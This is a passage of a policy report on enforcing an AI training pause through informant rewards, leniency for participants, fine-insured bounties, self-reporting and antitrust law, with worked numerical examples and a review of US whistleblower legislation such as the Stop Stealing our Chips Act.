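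When the sanction is only $50 million, the authority has other ways to persuade her. If it could raise the chance of a sanction to 60%, the award would be worth $6 million, which is enough. Raising her share to the SEC's maximum of 30% would make the award worth only $4.5 million, which is not enough. An anonymous channel reduces L instead. If it halves the chance that her employer identifies her, and so halves her expected loss, an award worth $3 million is enough.

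But these are averages. With a $500 million sanction, she has a 30% chance of receiving $100 million and a 70% chance of losing $5 million and getting no award. Her salary also stops at once, while any award arrives after the case ends. A cautious person would therefore need a larger sanction than the formula suggests.

Leading AI researchers may have far more than $5 million to lose. Beri and Baker cite a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. At the same odds, a researcher with that much at stake would report only if the sanction exceeded about $1.7 billion, while a data-centre technician who risks $300,000 in wages would report for any sanction above $5 million. Rewards are therefore likely to work best on the staff who know least about the model, but the verifier may need only a technician who can direct inspectors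 to an undeclared building.

Money is seldom the only motive. Let C be the amount the engineer would pay to avoid having kept quiet. She then reports when

p × s × F + C > L

A reward worth $3 million lowers the amount C has to exceed from $5 million to $2 million. It therefore changes the decision of people who are troubled by the violation, but not enough to give up their careers for nothing.

The engineer's moral motive to report may also depend on the chance of success if she cares about stopping the project. Suppose she values stopping it at $10 million. At a 30% chance of success, this adds $3 million to the $3 million expected reward, and she reports. At a 10% chance, the moral motive and the reward are worth $1 million each, and she doesn't. An authority that neglects tips therefore weakens the moral motive as well as the financial one.

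An informant who is promised a percentage of the fine gets nothing if there is no fine, and many plausible penalties for breaking a pause raise no money. A regulator might shut down the data centre, confiscate the chips or withdraw a licence, and a court might send executives to prison. Voluntary commitments like those in the White House accord carry no fines, and a treaty might answer violations with trade sanctions or military threats. A pause law that relied on such penalties would need to pay informants a fixed reward from public funds. Informants would then be paid even if the violator went bankrupt, but legislators would have to choose the sum in advance.

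### Why people report

Beri and Baker studied what motivates real whistleblowers. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. The researchers spent 90 to 180 minutes per case reading interviews, news reports and academic articles, and recorded 58 details about each. Where the evidence was unclear, they gave a range.

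| What Beri and Baker found | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower had a moral motive | at least 87% |
| Whistleblower had a grudge | at least 33% |
| Whistleblower had a financial motive | 27% |
| Someone retaliated | 57–67% |
| Employer dismissed the whistleblower unjustly | 20–30% |
| Whistleblower received death threats | 13–23% |
| Whistleblower's career suffered | 43–57% |
| Whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |

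Only four of the 30 reported through a process that could have paid them, so the low figure for financial motives doesn't show that rewards are ineffective. Money may have been the only motive in just one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme.

Whistleblowers' accounts of their moral motives are open to doubt, because they have good reason to present themselves as principled. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case and by looking at colleagues who knew but kept quiet. They also cite a 2010 study by Kesselheim and colleagues of 26 people who reported drug companies under the False Claims Act, a US law that gives informants a share of what the government recovers. They could expect large payments, yet the motives they named most were integrity, justice and altruism. These are also self-reports, so some doubt remains.

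Retaliation was common, and fear of it discouraged at least 43% of the whistleblowers before they reported. At least 40% doubted that anyone would act on what they said. In the engineer's decision, L represents the first worry and p the second. About half of the 30 first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report outside it. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is quick for a fraud lasting several years, but a forbidden training run could finish in under a year.

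Beri and Baker acknowledge the limits of their sample. The whistleblower succeeded in every case, so the sample can't show what separates people who report from people who don't. Suppose 1,000 employees know about violations at their companies and 50 report them. If 43 of the 50 acted partly from conscience, conscience would look decisive, even if 800 of the 950 who kept quiet were just as troubled. The cases are also famous ones, which probably explains why so few of the whistleblowers sought anonymity. Someone who stays anonymous is unlikely to appear on a list of notable whistleblowers.

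The study also covers only thirty cases. Even if they were a fair sample of all whistleblowers, the true rate of retaliation could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. I would rely on the study for what whistleblowers commonly face, but much less for how many more people would come forward for a reward.

Experiments test the effect of rewards more directly. In a review that Beri and Baker cite, Wallmeier (2023) finds that financial rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. The laboratory cartels of Bigoni and her colleagues also responded more strongly to rewards than to leniency alone. But participants don't lose their careers by reporting, so L in the formula stays close to zero, and a regulator can't use these results to work out how large the reward must be for an AI researcher.

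### Objections to paying informants

A large reward might attract false tips. Most tips the SEC receives are useless, but Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed. Suppose the fine is $500 million and a violator has a 30% chance of having to pay it. If the authority never fines an innocent company, breaking the rule raises a company's expected fine by $150 million. If false tips lead the authority to fine 20% of the companies that comply, a compliant company already expects to pay $100 million, so breaking the rule adds only $50 million. Investigating tips accurately is therefore more important than discouraging them.

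Sorting tips takes time, however. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has had only 30–50 staff for tens of thousands of tips a year. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that lawyers who represent whistleblowers say AI is causing a surge of tips, some of which may turn into strong cases. The SEC's yearly total does not yet show a surge, and it fell slightly in fiscal 2026. If a verifier had to inspect a data centre after each serious tip, a company could use false tips to burden its rivals, so the verifier would need some way to check claims with little effort before sending inspectors.

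Payment could also crowd out conscience, because a person who would have reported out of duty may not want to look mercenary. Wallmeier finds the experimental evidence conflicting. The formula suggests that the danger is greatest when rewards are small. Suppose an engineer's conscience is worth $5.2 million to her and reporting would cost her $5 million, so that she would report without a reward. With a $5 million sanction, the reward is worth $300,000 to her on average, and she will stay silent if being paid lowers the value of her conscience by more than $500,000. With a $500 million sanction, the reward is worth $30 million, and she would report even if payment destroyed her moral motive entirely. A regulator that worries about crowding out should therefore offer either large rewards or none.

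Employers object that rewards encourage staff to bypass internal channels, so the company loses the chance to correct a problem itself. The SEC doesn't require informants to report internally, but it may raise their award if they do. Whether a pause should also encourage internal reporting depends on who ordered the violation. An internal report could stop a training run within days if a subsidiary was acting without head office's knowledge, but if the chief executive ordered the run, the report would warn the violators and give them time to move the chips.

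An award larger than the sanction could also invite collusion, so Beri and Baker would keep it smaller. If the sanction were $10 million and the award $15 million, a company and one of its engineers could break the law together, pay the fine, collect the award and split the $5 million profit.

Even when the award is smaller than the sanction, a company and an employee can still gain by colluding. A company that expected inspectors to catch it could ask a trusted employee to report first and hand back most of the award. With a 30% award, this could reduce the company's net loss from a $500 million fine to as little as about $350 million. The SEC's practice of cutting awards to participants makes the scheme less profitable, but only if investigators learn of the arrangement.

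Within these limits, Givati (2016) finds that the best award rises with what the violator stands to gain and what the informant stands to lose. Both are large in AI, so Beri and Baker, who cite this result, suggest paying more than the SEC's 10–30% unless the sanctions are already large enough to make up for it. They also warn that introducing very high sanctions and awards all at once could turn AI companies against other rules, such as audits, so they would consider expanding a programme gradually.

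### Paying employees to report cartels

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division began offering rewards in July 2025. Congress has not given it a reward law like the SEC's, so it uses existing powers through a partnership with the US Postal Service. According to the department's announcement, the programme covers antitrust crimes that affect the Postal Service, its revenues or its property. An informant can receive 15–30% of a criminal fine of at least $1 million.

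The first award came in January 2026. EBLOCK, which runs online auctions of used cars, had bought a company whose employees were rigging bids with another firm and placing fake bids to raise prices. EBLOCK didn't act immediately to stop this. It agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine, and the informant received $1 million, according to the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*. The Postal Service's role in the case was slight, since the conspirators had only sent some documents by post.

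The programme is open to people who took part in a cartel, provided they did not coerce others or clearly lead it. According to Gibson Dunn's *DOJ Antitrust Division Announces New Whistleblower Reward Program* (2025), they can generally apply for individual leniency as well, so a participant who reports early enough might receive both immunity and a share of the fine. A similar arrangement would help the researcher in the first section, whose evidence about the forbidden model could otherwise convict him.

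In King & Spalding's *The Antitrust Division's New Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026), a former Division official who helped launch the programme describes its effect on companies. If a sales assistant knows that her employer has fixed prices and the likely fine is $100 million, as StarKist's was, she could receive $15 million to $30 million for reporting it. But if the company's lawyers obtain a leniency marker first, she has to cooperate as part of the company's application and will probably no longer qualify for a reward, so she has a reason to report before they obtain one.

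She doesn't know when the lawyers will act, so waiting puts her award at risk. If there is a 10% chance each week that the company takes the marker, a month's delay reduces the expected value of her award by about a third. A personal subpoena would also make her ineligible.

If the assistant reports first, the company can no longer use the route that automatically protects its staff, because the Division has already heard of the conduct from someone else. If she took part in the price-fixing and obtains individual leniency, the company may get none, because the Division grants leniency to only one company or individual per conspiracy. Omeed Assefi, a senior Division official, said when announcing the first award that "the race is faster now". Unlike the race between cartel members, this one needs only one company and an employee who might report it.

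Informants may still qualify for a reward after the Division has opened an investigation, for example by explaining coded emails or identifying another participant, and several informants can share up to 30% of the fine. If employees report internally first and then go to the Division within 120 days, it treats the date of the internal report as the date they came forward. A verifier could copy both rules. Paying later informants would help because the first person to report a secret data centre may know where it is without knowing what it trains.

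The main weakness is that the Division can refuse to pay, and the informant can't ask a court to review the decision, according to Whistleblower Network News' *DOJ and Postal Service Forms Breakthrough Antitrust Whistleblower Award Program*. By contrast, Congress has made securities awards mandatory. An AI programme that left payment to officials' discretion would make the engineer less confident of being paid, especially if her report embarrassed the government.

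### Fine-insured bounties

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed replacing most criminal enforcement with private rewards. His Overcoming Bias blog post *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* combines three changes: everyone would have to carry insurance that covers large legal penalties, fines would replace prison for almost every crime, and anyone who gathered evidence and convinced a court that a particular person was guilty would receive a bounty. In a later post, *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, he calls this a fine-insured bounty system.

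Hanson would set the fine at the harm done by one more crime, divided by the chance of catching it, plus enforcement costs. If a secret training run did $100 million of harm and bounty hunters caught one run in five, the fine would be $500 million plus those costs. A company planning such a run would then expect to pay for all the harm it caused. Its insurer would be liable for the fine, and so would have reason to inspect the company's data centres and ask what its chips were for. Insurance would also cover the fines of violators that can't pay, like Bumble Bee in the tuna cartel.

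Hanson expects the bounty to be much smaller than the fine, and he warns that this gap could lead hunters to sell their silence. If the fine is $500 million and the bounty $100 million, a hunter with proof could offer the insurer silence for $300 million, and each would be $200 million better off. Hanson notes that such deals are risky for the insurer, because another hunter may find the same evidence, and the first may be bluffing, secretly recording the negotiation, or planning to demand more money later. Where the gap is large, he would still ban these deals and most contact between hunters and insurers.

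SEC-style rewards have the same problem. In the earlier example, with a $500 million sanction, the engineer expects to receive $30 million from reporting and lose $5 million by it. Her report would cost the company $150 million on average, so it could pay her $26 million to keep quiet and both would gain. But it would have to do the same for everyone who could report, and with seven such insiders the payments would exceed the expected fine. A company that expected a lasting lead in AI might pay even that, since exposure would also end the project. Hush money is therefore a greater threat when the team is small, and a pause law should make it a separate offence.

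Andrew Quinn applies the idea to AI in *Fine-insured bounties as AI deterrent*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He imagines Arkansas imposing a $1,000 fine on anyone who tries to advance AI and giving the money to whoever turns them in. In a team of ten, one member who reported the rest would collect $9,000. This resembles Spagnolo's reward for the first to confess, and it makes every new colleague a potential informant. Quinn suggests that insurers would charge more to people with a history of buying AI chips, much as they do to drivers who run red lights. He calls the plan a "hare-brained scheme" and says the fine should be far higher.

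Either version assumes a great deal about enforcement. Hanson leaves judges to decide who is guilty and assumes that the law already defines crimes sensibly. A court could decide whether a company exceeded 10²⁴ operations, but it would struggle to decide whether someone had tried to "push the state of AI forward". The fine also depends on an estimate of harm, and experts disagree enormously about how much a secret superintelligence project might do. At the high end of their estimates, the fine would exceed what any insurer could pay. Hanson would still need another punishment for people who operate without insurance, so the state would have to find and close uninsured projects itself.

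## Who can confess when one company breaks a pause alone

Leniency works by making a cartel member afraid that its partners will report it. A company that secretly keeps training AI during a pause needs no agreement with a rival, so no rival holds evidence against it.

In the confession game, mistrust alone could break up a cartel worth up to 60 to each member. A company without a partner only compares V − 10 with 0. It would confess if the violation were worth less than 10, but then it would never have started. Landeo and Spier (2018), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency*, attribute the difference to the effect of one violator's report on the others. Each report raises the chance that the authority catches those who stay silent, so everyone in a group has a reason to report early. A lone violator faces only the chance that the authority finds the offence without a report.

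But a company has employees, and it buys chips, space and electricity from other firms. Some of these employees or suppliers could confess in place of the missing partner.

### Substitutes for the second conspirator

A substitute must know enough to expose the run and face a penalty that makes immunity worth having. The table assumes a pause law that punishes anyone who knowingly helps with a forbidden run.

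| Participant | What it could tell the verifier | Penalty it faces | What immunity is worth to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives who ordered the run | The purpose, the sites, the budget and who approved it | Prison and personal fines | A lot, but they also gain most if the run succeeds |
| Researchers and engineers | What the model is and how much computation it has used | Possibly prison | A lot, if they expect exposure |
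| Cloud host | Who pays, how many chips they use and for how long | A fine | The fine it expects to pay |
| Chip reseller | Who bought the chips and where the first delivery went | A fine, perhaps with export-control charges | Little, unless it covers the other charges |
| Power supplier | Where the load is and how large it is | Usually none | Nothing |
| Second company in a joint secret project | Almost everything | The same as the first company | As much as to a cartel member |

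Only a second company that joins the violation is a cartel partner in the full sense, and a developer can work alone to avoid the risk that such a partner will confess. Leniency might therefore prevent some joint projects between companies that each lack the chips or staff to violate the pause alone.

Researchers are a more promising substitute because a project needs several of them. Suppose a team has 30 members, and each has a 2% chance of confessing during the run. A researcher who stays silent then faces about a 50% risk of exposure, compared with 10% from inspectors alone. In a team of five, the risk is only about 17%. Landeo and Spier similarly find in their theory that leniency discourages large group offences in favour of smaller ones.

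The calculation assumes that each researcher decides independently, but a violator would choose people who trust one another. Senior people may also respond to leniency by bribing officials. *Corruption, organized crime and the bright side of subversion of law*, a theoretical study by Gamba, Immordino and Piccolo, finds that when the law gives amnesty to low-ranking criminals who cooperate, their bosses respond this way. A pause regulator should therefore not let a single official decide what happens to a confession.

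A chip reseller may have broken more than one law. Luz and Spagnolo (2017), in *Leniency, Collusion, Corruption, and Whistleblowing*, describe this problem in public procurement. Firms that rig bids often bribe officials too, so immunity from antitrust penalties may not be enough to make them confess. Suppose a reseller faces a $20 million fine under the pause law and a $50 million fine for breaking export controls. With a 10% chance of discovery, staying silent costs it $7 million on average. Confessing would spare it the $20 million fine but give prosecutors the evidence for the $50 million one. Spagnolo (2016), in FREE Policy Briefs, proposes a single office where firms and individuals can report several crimes and receive leniency for all of them.

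A power supplier that has committed no offence needs no immunity. A pause law could pay it for information or require it to report any new connection above a certain size. Mandatory reporting is cheaper, and it works even if the supplier suspects nothing.

### A developer and its cloud host

The cloud host is a separate company with its own profits to protect. Suppose a developer rents several thousand undeclared chips for six months, and the host discovers after signing that the developer is using them to train a forbidden model. The host expects to earn $30 million from the contract, and the developer values the project at $1 billion. Each faces a $100 million fine, but the first to report pays nothing. Without a report, inspectors have a 10% chance of proving the offence.

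Under the confession game's formula, the host should stay silent only if it is at least 71% sure that the developer will. The developer should stay silent even if it thinks there is only a 5% chance that the host will. But the host knows that the prize is so large that the developer would lose far too much by confessing. It can therefore be almost certain of the developer's silence, so neither company rushes to confess first.

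The host then risks being caught only by inspectors. If it can claim immunity at any time, it does best to collect the last payment and then confess, because staying silent after that would bring it no more money and leave it with an expected fine of $10 million. By then, however, the training run is over. The developer could prevent even this late confession by holding back more than $10 million of the price until prosecutors can no longer bring a case.

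A deadline would stop the host from waiting, because it could claim immunity only by reporting promptly once it knew what the chips were for. It would still stay silent, since silence is worth $20 million after subtracting the expected fine and confessing yields nothing. To change its decision, the regulator could raise the host's fine above $300 million or offer a reward of more than $20 million, which could come out of the developer's fine.

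The host's own employees could have the same effect. If there were a 25% chance that one of its technicians would report the run, the total chance of exposure would rise to about 33%. The expected fine would then be $32.5 million, more than the contract is worth, so the host would do better to confess first. Rewards for individual staff can therefore give the host a reason to seek leniency, even though the developer poses no threat to it.

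An indemnity could undo this. If the developer promises to pay any fine the host receives, the host loses nothing by exposure and has no reason to confess, even if the fine is raised or a technician might talk. The promise costs the developer $10 million on average, or 1% of what it hopes to gain. A court might refuse to enforce the promise, but the developer could deposit the money abroad in advance. Only a reward of more than $30 million, the full value of the contract, would then persuade the host to confess. A pause law should make such indemnities an offence and threaten the host's managers with prison, which an indemnity can't cover.

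The developer can solve this problem more completely by secretly owning the host through a shell company. The same owner then receives the profits and pays the fines, so the two companies are effectively one violator again. Leniency could even help the owner, because the host can confess first when inspectors get close and cut the combined fines from $200 million to $100 million. To prevent this, the regulator would have to treat companies under common control as a single applicant, require applicants to name their ultimate owners, and withdraw immunity from any that lied.

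Both arrangements let accomplices cooperate when the authority wants them to compete. Feess and Walzl, in *Self-reporting in optimal law enforcement when there are criminal teams*, warn that setting violators against each other may itself encourage them to cooperate. They find that charging less than the maximum fine when both violators confess can be better, because a harsh penalty for that outcome gives the pair more reason to coordinate.

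Leniency can also help the developer and host trust each other enough to make an illegal deal. A developer that pays in advance for forbidden computing can't sue if the host keeps the money and supplies nothing. Without leniency, its threat to report the host is not credible, because it would be fined too. If it could report without being fined, the threat would be credible, and the host would deliver. Buccirossi and Spagnolo (2005), in *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions*, find that badly designed leniency can in this way enable one-off illegal deals that would not otherwise happen. Barring the developer from immunity removes its threat. But the host could still threaten to report the developer, so it could safely supply the chips first and collect payment later.

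### When a company reports itself

Self-disclosure doesn't depend on having an accomplice to fear. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, set out when this works. In their theory, the authority examines each party with probability p and imposes a sanction s on any violator it finds. A violator that reports itself pays r instead and avoids examination. It does so when

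r ≤ p × s

A company facing a 10% chance of examination and a $100 million fine would confess if the penalty for confessing were $10 million or less. If inspectors missed half the violations at the sites they examined, that limit would fall to $5 million.

The reduced penalty also affects who breaks the rule. If r is $10 million, only companies that would gain more than $10 million break the rule, just as they would without self-reporting, but now they all confess. If r is $5 million, companies that would gain between $5 million and $10 million also break it. If r is $15 million, nobody confesses. Kaplow and Shavell therefore set r equal to p × s, which gets every violator to confess without weakening deterrence. Because r rises with p, the discount should shrink as evidence accumulates. Once inspectors have a satellite image of the warehouse and a 60% chance of proving the offence, the penalty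 for confessing should be $60 million.

The authority saves effort because it no longer has to examine those who confess. This would matter little under a pause, since there would be few violators. Even if 20 out of 100 companies were cheating and all of them confessed, inspectors who examined 10% of the rest would make eight visits instead of ten. The main benefit would be ending the violation early. Kaplow and Shavell mention this benefit only in a footnote, using the example of a toxic spill.

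Some violators stay silent even when a discount is available, because they underestimate the risk or know that the authority is unlikely to catch them. A company that has hidden its chips well enough to face only a 2% risk of being caught would pay no more than $2 million to confess. If the regulator lowered the penalty for confessing companies to that level, it would tempt every company that stood to gain more than $2 million from a violation. Self-disclosure therefore tends to come from the violators that inspectors would most likely have found anyway.

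The theory also lets violators keep what they gained from the offence. A company that reports a secret training run would have to stop the run and presumably delete the model. If it loses G by doing so, it confesses only when

r + G ≤ p × s

A company that expects a $10 million fine for a secret project worth $1 billion would not confess even if confessing carried no penalty, because it would lose the project. A company that expects a decisive lead has even more to lose. The regulator could let confessors keep their models, but then any company could build a forbidden model, confess, and keep it for $10 million.

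Self-disclosure is more useful when G is small. A team might exceed the computing limit by mistake, a run might fail, or a new chief executive might inherit a project she never wanted. A reduced penalty gives these companies a reason to report the problem instead of hiding it, and the regulator loses little by offering it.

### A private pause as the cartel

So far, this report has assumed that the pause is law and a secret training run is the offence. If companies agree to a pause among themselves, antitrust law could make the pause itself the offence. Suppose three developers sign a contract to stop large training runs for six months, with an auditor to check them and penalties for cheating. If one came to regret the deal, it could ask the Antitrust Division for a marker and hand over the contract instead of training in secret. If prosecutors treated the pause as an unlawful restriction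 of output, that company would receive immunity, its rivals would face fines, and the pause would end.

Felstead points out that the commitments, notices, checks and penalties that make a pause effective also establish that the companies had an agreement. Prosecutors would be able to see from the auditor's logs that each company had kept to it.

How likely this is depends on which legal test applies. Courts condemn a "naked" output restriction without considering its purpose, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* concludes that a safety justification probably wouldn't save such an agreement. Under the more lenient rule of reason, courts weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Prosecutors would be unlikely to bring criminal charges over a pause they expected a court to judge under the rule of reason, so immunity would have little value.

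Customers can sue without waiting for prosecutors. Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They claim that the companies' leaders illegally agreed to slow down when they publicly supported Amodei's essay, and that this makes paid subscriptions less valuable. The case is at an early stage, and public statements are much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract. But Mathur-Ashton's *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (2026) reported in November that a federal judge had refused SpaceXAI's request to separate itself from the case. Such lawsuits give companies more reason to report a private pause first, because leniency also limits the damages they can owe.

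A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department intends to challenge a plan. While a favourable letter stood, the company would have no reason to apply for leniency. Lent and Schwartz (2026) report in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* that the department relaunched these letters in July 2026, but withdrew one from 1987 the following month. A letter also wouldn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. An existing policy statement protects companies that share technical information about cyber threats, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that it doesn't necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development.

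Congress could go further by amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which gives joint research projects the more lenient test and limits the damages they may owe. The act currently excludes agreements that restrict output. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead 2026) proposes allowing such restrictions when they demonstrably reduce risk, subject to a time limit and review. Lawsuits would still be possible, but harder to win and less costly for the companies.

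A statute that itself ordered the pause would avoid most of these difficulties, but it should explicitly protect companies that exchange records to check one another's compliance. American legislation would not bind competition authorities elsewhere, such as the European Commission, which fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to cut emissions more than the law required, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*.

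The strongest remedies have the least support. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging." The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed a panel of antitrust experts and found that almost nobody wanted Congress to write a special exemption. The most common view was that guidance from the agencies would be enough. Guidance might reassure companies about sharing test results, but a company that relied on it to join a private pause would be depending on officials not to change their minds.

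### Whom to spare and whom to pay

Under a statutory pause, immunity should go to participants whom the law could punish and who did not start the project, such as researchers, engineers, cloud hosts and chip resellers. Many will also need payment, because immunity removes the penalty for confessing but doesn't replace a researcher's career or the host's $30 million contract. The electrician, or a procurement clerk who handled the invoices innocently, needs only payment and protection from retaliation.

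The US rule of giving immunity to only one applicant may be too strict here. Landeo and Spier find that giving the second person to report a smaller penalty discount is most useful when the first person's evidence isn't enough for a conviction. The cloud host and a researcher may each hold only part of the evidence, so a verifier would want to hear from both.

Leniency programmes usually exclude the organiser because it could otherwise plan the offence around its own immunity. A developer could recruit a host, train for as long as it seemed safe, then report first and leave the host to be punished. Hosts that foresaw this might refuse to take part, which is an argument for letting organisers apply. Economic theory offers another argument. Landeo and Spier cite Kobayashi (1992), who found that the plea bargains that deter most can give the lowest penalty to the most culpable defendant.

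Kobayashi's result concerns two defendants whom prosecutors have already identified, but a verifier may not know that a secret run exists. If a chief executive offered to reveal one, turning her away would be a mistake. The verifier could offer her a shorter sentence and her company a smaller fine, provided they stopped the run and surrendered the model. Full immunity would remain available only to the people and firms they had recruited.

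## What the law offers AI insiders today

Lawmakers have mostly given AI workers only one of the four things an authority can offer an insider, protection from retaliation. California and the European Union already protect some AI workers, and Congress is considering a federal law that would protect more. None of these measures pays informants or gives immunity to people who took part in a violation. The main bill that would pay informants is the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026), which deals with smuggled AI chips. It is the closest model for rewards under a pause agreement because it would pay insiders to reveal chips hidden from the authorities.

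### A share of the fine for smuggled chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the rules, often can't tell where chips end up. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) found that one BIS officer was responsible for investigations and inspections across all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain over 2.9 million AI chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The case came to light only when a research firm took a Huawei chip apart, according to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank where Grunewald was a researcher.

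Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the bill in April 2025 to bring such cases out sooner. An informant would report through a secure website, or anonymously through a lawyer. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether the report was credible and, if so, open a formal investigation. If the case ended in a fine, the informant could receive 10–30% of the money collected, depending on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was. The programme copies the SEC's. Foreigners would qualify unless they are on a US sanctions or export blacklist.

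The possible awards are large because BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction. If a smuggler sent 4,000 H100s to a forbidden destination, the shipment would be worth $100 million at about $25,000 per chip, the price Grunewald's figures imply. The fine could reach $200 million and the award $60 million, far more than a data-centre technician would need to make reporting worthwhile. But BIS rarely collects such sums. IAPS puts BIS's total penalties, civil and criminal, at $29 million in the median year since 2011.

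The U.S. Senate text departs from the SEC model in ways that would matter under a pause:

- The department "may" pay an award. If it does, the award must be at least 10%, but the text doesn't oblige it to pay or let an informant appeal against a refusal. Rewards for reporting cartels have the same weakness.
- Awards come only from fines, although the programme also invites tips that lead to forfeiture. If the government seized the 4,000 chips and the smuggler had no money for a fine, the informant would get nothing.
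- The text contains no immunity clause, and it neither bars participants from awards nor tells the department to pay them less. A reseller's clerk who helped to ship the chips could claim a share of the fine and still face prosecution on her own evidence.
- Compliance staff and internal auditors generally can't claim awards for what they learn in those jobs. The exceptions apply when reporting is necessary to prevent significant financial harm, when the company is obstructing an investigation, or when 120 days have passed since they raised the matter internally. A forbidden training run might cause no financial harm and finish within the 120 days, so a pause law should add an exception for danger to the public.

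Senators also loosened the bill's deadlines. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) gave the department 180 days to finish most investigations and required it to update the informant every 30 days. The amended text requires only that it finish in a "reasonable amount of time" and send updates every 90 days. Grunewald, who supports the bill, warns that an insider is unlikely to risk a career for a reward that might take a decade to arrive.

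Fines would also finance the programme. Under the amended text, the fund would receive only fines from cases that began with an informant's tip or depended on one, so it would start empty and BIS would have to cover the early costs from its ordinary budget. Grunewald and IAPS both argue that BIS already collects enough in fines to get the programme running within a year or two, but that argument doesn't hold under this restriction. IAPS also worried that BIS might pursue unjust penalties if it could spend the fund on general enforcement. The amended text allows such spending, but only after the department has paid all outstanding awards.

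Grunewald's most serious doubt is that BIS may be unable to collect fines from violators abroad, which would leave informants without an award. Many smugglers are small resellers in places such as Singapore or Malaysia, with no US presence and too little money to pay a fine in proportion to the offence. He replies that many of the companies involved are large and have assets or business in the United States. The same would be true of the leading American developers under a pause, so this objection matters less for them than for a foreign project.

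Insiders sometimes report chip smuggling without a reward. In early 2025 Singapore arrested three people on suspicion of diverting AI servers worth $390 million, after what IAPS describes as an anonymous tip. US programmes pay for some related reports. A Treasury programme rewards tips about money laundering and sanctions violations, but IAPS notes that a penalty from BIS alone doesn't qualify. The Justice Department has a pilot programme that covers some import and export offences, according to National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*.

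The Senate passed the chip bill unanimously in May 2026 (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its own version in April by 43 votes to 1, the latest action listed on wtfvote.us' tracking page for the House bill, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The House bill pays rewards only when the collected fine exceeds $1 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, while the amended Senate text has no minimum.

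Little time remains to reconcile them. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026), and bills that have not become law by then lapse. One option is for negotiators to add the reward programme to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reported that members of both parties wanted to use that bill for tighter chip controls.

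### Protection for people who report a danger

US whistleblower law mostly protects people who report that someone has broken the law, so it is little help when the dangerous activity is legal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that no single federal statute covers private employees. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only when government employees make them. Most state laws, though not New York's, cover only reports of legal violations.

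Companies can also use contracts to keep people quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill these gaps. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes two kinds of report that the bill would protect. The first concerns security vulnerabilities that could let hackers or foreign entities acquire AI technology. The second concerns "AI violations", which include breaches of federal law on AI and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. The employee would need only a reasonable belief that the problem exists. She could report it to Congress, the Justice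 Department or her employer, according to LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026).

If the company retaliated, she could win her job back and twice the pay she had lost. The doubling matters because retaliation is hard to prove. If she lost $200,000 in wages during her case, winning would bring her $400,000. With a 50% chance of winning, she would recover her lost wages on average, whereas ordinary back pay would cover only half of them. Double back pay does less for people who hold equity. An engineer on $300,000 a year who spent two years out of work would receive $1.2 million, well short of what Kokotajlo put at risk.

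The Act would also bar the arbitration clauses that companies use to keep disputes out of court. Grassley argues in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourages staff from reporting. Twenty-two groups signed a letter supporting his bill.

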